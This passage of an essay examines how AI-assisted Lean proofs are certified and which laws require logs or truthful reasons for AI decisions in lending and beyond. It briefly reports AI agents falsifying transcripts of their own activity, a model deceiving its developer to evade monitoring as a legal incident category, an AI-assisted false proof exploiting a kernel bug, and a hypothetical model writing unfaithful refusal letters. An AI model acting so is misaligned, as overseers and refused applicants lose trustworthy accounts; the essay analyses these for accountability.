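They do have to check several other things. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge released an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified within a day that the formal statement is the right one, that the code compiles and proves that statement, and that independent checkers accept the proof.

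The kernel cannot check whether the first criterion is met. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Of 290 results that OpenAI published with Lean code in October, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

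Checkers can also have faults. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the forum user skybrian quotes the developers' account of an AI-assisted false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that exploited a kernel bug in July 2026. The developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving a report of the bug. For the Riemann hypothesis, the communities used several checkers, two of which come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

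A certificate covers the formal proof, not the prose published with it. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the accompanying written argument. If the formal statement is right, the theorem still holds, but a reader who took the written argument for a description of the checked proof would be misled, as a reader of an unfaithful reasoning trace would be.

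In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) object to the whole practice. They argue that a theorem becomes knowledge only when people have read, criticised and absorbed its proof, and that large numbers of unreadable proofs use up the attention this takes. This is a serious objection concerning mathematics as a way of understanding things, but it gives no reason to doubt a theorem that has passed all four checks. A certificate does not show whether the system acted properly, since a proof copied from a mathematician's private files would be just as valid.

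Few decisions about people can be certified this way. Experts had vetted the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone proved it, but nobody has written an agreed formal statement of "this customer deserves her money back", and the shop and the customer may disagree about what it should contain. A prediction of re-arrest can be stated exactly, but no proof can establish in advance what a person will do. Even a formal proof that the 900-dollar refund complied with the policy would need the premise that a manager had approved it. Anyone could enter that premise into Lean, which can't check whether it is true.

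Software that carries out a decision is easier to certify. The supplier could prove that its payment code never pays more than 200 dollars unless the order system holds an approval, so the shop would not have to trust the supplier's tests. A hospital could also prove that its program ranks kidney patients exactly by the published weights for need and expected benefit. A patient like Tom, who is number 57 on the list, may accept that proof and still object to the weights.

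## Do laws ask for records, reasons or mechanisms?

The law where Tom lives determines whether he can make the hospital defend its weights. Laws that apply to AI decisions mostly require either a record of what a system did or the reasons for a decision about a person. None of the duties below requires anyone to explain what a neural network computed, although some strictly require the stated reasons to be true. Several of these laws have changed since 2025, and some of the best-known duties do not apply yet.

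| Law | What it demands | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Logs, kept for at least six months | Applies to credit and similar uses from 2 December 2027 |
| California's SB 53 | A report of a critical incident within 15 days | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | A report of a critical incident within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's AI Safety Measures Act | A yearly independent audit | Audits start in 2028 |
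| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Reasons for a decision that relied on a high-risk system | Not postponed, but its practical effect is unclear |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 15 | Reasons for an automated decision | In force |
| US Regulation B | Specific reasons for refusing credit | In force, but guidance on complex models has gone |

### Six months of logs

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems for the uses listed in its Annex III, such as hiring, education and judging creditworthiness. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life, so that people can trace their operation and notice risks. The provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it, must each keep the logs they control for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26).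 Other laws can change this period, and banks keep these logs with the files that financial law already requires.

Article 12 specifies the contents of a log only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. That log must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match and who verified the result. For lending systems, the article states the purposes of logging but doesn't list what the log must contain. A lender might store only the time and score of each application and argue that this is enough, but nobody could then check why the system refused a particular person.

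These duties were to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that, six days before that date, an amendment postponed them, and that credit assessment is among the uses affected. The amended text, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, sets the new date at 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products, such as machinery, that other EU safety laws cover. A lender that refuses a loan this month therefore has no duty under the AI Act to log the decision. In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the legislators blame the postponement on delays in writing technical standards and in setting up national authorities.

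### Reports and audits for the largest developers

The American state laws in the table cover developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) compares the deadlines for reporting a critical safety incident. California requires a report within 15 days, and only if an incident has definitely happened. New York will require one within 72 hours, even if there is only a reasonable belief that an incident has happened.

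According to IRMI, an insurance publisher, a New York incident report must give the date of the event, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short plain description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. IRMI's list does not include the cause. A developer can usually supply the required facts from its logs within three days, whereas investigating the neural network could take far longer.

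California's definition of a critical safety incident includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer can establish this from the model's behaviour, without proving that any representation inside the network amounted to an intention to deceive. If an agent had falsified transcripts of its own activity, as OpenAI's agents did before the attack on Hugging Face, the developer could show this by comparing the transcripts with an independent log.

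Illinois adds a requirement for outside audits. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that a large developer must hire an independent third party every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act and assesses its internal controls. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds that auditors must have proven expertise in the safety of frontier models and no financial conflicts. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report, and send both to the state.

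Such an audit is about the company's conduct, and its scope depends partly on the safety framework that each developer must write for itself. If a developer promised in its framework to search for internal signs of deception before every release, the auditor would probably have to check that the search took place. The audit could then include mechanistic evidence, but only because the developer had chosen to promise the search.

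These laws give little direct help to people harmed by a model. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits under their Acts. California leaves civil penalties to its attorney general, the firm notes, though employees there can sue over retaliation for whistleblowing.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

European data-protection law gives the affected person more. The main authority is the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The case began when a mobile phone company refused a woman known as CK a contract costing 10 euros a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but the agency argued that trade secrecy meant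 it didn't have to tell her more than it already had.

The agency had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data equal weight. The score it showed her indicated very good credit, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this information was inadequate, but the agency added nothing and the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. A second court appointed an expert, who proposed that CK should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor and the ranges that earned each value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

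The Court of Justice held that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. It did not adopt the expert's list, and it said that a complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A system's complexity does not excuse a company from explaining it. The court suggested that an Austrian judge could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result. Wachter and colleagues proposed this kind of counterfactual, and a company can produce one by rerunning the system with different data, without examining the inside of a network.

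The word "actually" means that the explanation must be true. If the real assessment differed from the one Dun & Bradstreet had described to CK, the agency had to explain how it reached the real one. The Austrian judge had asked whether CK must receive enough information to confirm that the explanation was accurate, but the ruling gives her no general right to that information. She can check that the personal data are correct. Where a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to the data-protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The ruling also held that Austria's rule normally denying access whenever it would compromise a trade secret was contrary to EU law.

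CK's dispute was still unresolved more than five years after the first Austrian court ruled in her favour. If the only log of her assessment had been deleted after six months, nobody could have recomputed her score by then.

Her right under Article 15 concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German agency SCHUFA, the same court held that a credit score can be such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes on the basis of a high-risk system's output. The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The Article 86 right applies only where other EU law does not already provide one.

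The 2026 amendment did not postpone Article 86, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply to Annex III uses until December 2027. A lender could argue that until then it has no high-risk system to explain, and an applicant could answer that Annex III already lists credit assessment.

### What an American lender must tell a refused applicant

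In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, require lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation by the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), states that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" and that the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The CFPB thinks more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.

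In an invented example, a woman applies for a $10,000 loan from a lender whose scorecard has a pass mark of 100.

| Factor | Her points | Average of applicants who only just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 25 | 40 |
| Time at current address | 10 | 22 | 24 |
| Existing debts | 29 | 33 | 34 |
| Payment history | 30 | 22 | 30 |
| Total | 89 | 102 | 128 |

The official interpretation gives two acceptable ways to pick the principal reasons. The lender may compare her with applicants who only just passed. She is 12 points behind them on time at her address and 5 behind on income, so time at her address comes first. Or the lender may compare her with all applicants. She is 20 points behind them on income and 14 behind on time at her address, so income comes first. If the letter gave only one reason, that reason would depend on which comparison the lender chose.

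A neural network doesn't assign separate points to income or address, so the lender has to estimate how much each factor mattered. It could rerun the model with changed inputs or use a feature-attribution method such as SHAP. The CFPB accepts other methods if their results are "substantially similar" to those of the two it describes, but both of those need points for each factor. The lender knows what the letter must do, but there is no agreed method for producing it.

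### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB once gave more detailed advice on this problem in two circulars. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that lenders still had to give reasons for credit decisions based on complex algorithms. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) dealt with lenders that ticked reasons on a standard form. It gave the example of a model that refuses an applicant because of her profession. A letter citing "insufficient projected income" would probably break the law, even if the lender believed that the profession mattered because of future earnings.

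The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The withdrawal removed no legal requirement, because the circulars were statements of policy that imposed none of their own. The second circular took its main point from a note in Regulation B, which says that a lender that used none of the factors on the form cannot comply by ticking the closest one. The duty to describe the real factors accurately is still in the official interpretation. Lenders and applicants have lost the regulator's explicit application of that duty to AI, including the example about the profession.

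A later change may have more effect on the evidence people need. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2026), its manual for examiners, reports that in April 2026 the bureau removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. The bureau now holds that the Act creates no liability for disparate impact, meaning unequal results from a practice that is neutral on its face. If a lender's records show that it refuses women twice as often as men, the CFPB will not treat the difference alone as a violation. Courts may read the statute differently, but on the bureau's reading an applicant has to show that the lender treated her differently because of her sex, so why the model refused her matters more.

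### Explanations that fit the wording

Suppose the lender now has a neural network decide and a language model write the refusal letters. The network refuses the woman mainly because of her profession, but the letter gives her income as the reason. The letter is plausible but unfaithful. It breaches Regulation B because income was not the main reason for the refusal, and it would fail the European court's test for the same reason.

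I doubt that a clear, sensible but untrue letter from a lender would satisfy Article 86, even though the article contains no word like "actually" or "accurately". The relevant words of the GDPR do not mention accuracy either, but the Court of Justice read them as requiring an explanation of what the company really did.

A lender can also mislead an applicant with a true reason. Under the official interpretation, it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". With an ordinary scorecard, most people would correctly guess that their residence was too short. But a network could have learned to mark down people who have lived at one address for a very long time, perhaps because of a quirk in its training data. An applicant who read "length of residence" might then stay where she was for another two years, which would lower her next score.

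None of these standards of truth requires a mechanistic account. To find out whether income was a principal reason, a regulator could rerun the application with a higher income and see whether the network approves it. This test can miss a factor if the network gets the same information from two places, such as an address and a phone number, because changing only one may have no effect. The regulator could change both together. Researchers with access to the network's activations might help the regulator find such pairs, but the lender's legal duty does not depend on that help.

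Article 74 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets authorities demand the source code of a high-risk system, but only if they need it to assess compliance and only after tests and documents have proved insufficient. The code would show how the lender prepares an application for the network, but little about why the network refused this one, because that depends on the weights. The authority's own experts would have to produce any mechanistic account.

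According to the CFPB, a lender is not liable for a faulty notice caused by an inadvertent clerical, mechanical or electronic error, provided that it had reasonable procedures to avoid such errors and corrects the error promptly. This plainly covers a letter sent to the wrong address, but it seems much less likely to cover a lender that chose an explanation method without testing it and sent thousands of people the wrong reasons.

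### Fool's gold

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, argue that the law should not require explainability while the usual methods are so poor. They share Rudin's objection that an explanation made afterwards need not reflect what led to the decision, and they call the methods "insincere-by-design". They also object that different explanations can fit the same decision. A refused applicant therefore can't rely on such an explanation to plan her next application, and nobody can use it to decide whether the decision deserves blame, which normally depends on why someone acted.

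They also share Rudin's preference for readable models, but accept that in medicine and some other fields this may mean giving up some accuracy. They think lawmakers should face that choice openly instead of accepting the "fool's gold" of explanations made afterwards.

Their criticism of the methods is sound, and the studies of cherry-picked counterfactuals and of attacks on LIME and SHAP support it. Their complaint about uniqueness is weaker than they suggest, because Regulation B's two methods put different reasons first even for the loan scorecard, which is as readable as a model can be. But anyone who sees the scorecard's table can see both reasons and why they differ.

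The best reply is that a duty to give true reasons is separate from the methods companies use to meet it. If the law requires the factors "actually considered", a lender that sends out insincere explanations breaks it. A lender that can't tell whether its explanations are sincere takes a legal risk every time it refuses someone, which gives it a reason to adopt the readable models that Babic and Cohen prefer. The duty can help people even when a company meets it badly. CK got as far as she did partly because Dun & Bradstreet had to explain her score, and its account did not match the refusal.

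This reply assumes that someone can detect false explanations. The one CK received was unusually easy to doubt, because a person with very good credit does not normally fail an assessment for a contract of 10 euros a month. Most applicants whose letter gives "income" as the reason have nothing to check it against. The argument is therefore much stronger for a regulator that can obtain the data and rerun the model than for an applicant on her own.

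### Who holds which documents

If the woman disputes her loan refusal, the documents available to each side depend on where she lives. The table assumes the European lender decides automatically.

| Holder | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Lender | The application, other recorded information used to assess it, the refusal notice, the reasons and any complaint alleging a violation, for 25 months | Her personal data and score; from December 2027, also the system's logs for at least six months |
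| Applicant | A notice within 30 days, with the reasons or an invitation to ask for them within 60 days | On request, a copy of her data and an explanation of how the lender actually used them |
| Regulator | Loan data in electronic form, if it examines the lender and asks for them | Any information it needs for an investigation, including trade secrets |

The American list of records a lender must keep, part of which BankersOnline reproduces, covers what the lender knew about the applicant and what it told her, but does not mention the model. If she sues after 20 months and the lender has replaced its network twice, it could produce her application and the letter but might be unable to rerun the version it used to refuse her. A careful lender would keep the old weights and settings for the same 25 months.

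In Europe the lender may have bought the score from an agency, as CK's phone company did. The agency then has the scoring method and the lender has the record of the refusal, so the applicant may have to write to both. If their accounts conflict, she can take the matter to the data-protection authority.

An American lender may also hold test results that nobody else can obtain. Suppose it checks for discrimination by rerunning its model on refused applications with women's first names changed to men's. Under Regulation B, the findings of a voluntary self-test are privileged if the test creates information that is not already in the loan files and the lender corrects any likely violation it finds. These reruns might qualify. A refused applicant could then learn that the lender had run the test, and how, but not what it found. If she sues and wins without the findings, she can recover her actual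 losses, her legal costs and up to $10,000 in punitive damages, according to the CFPB.
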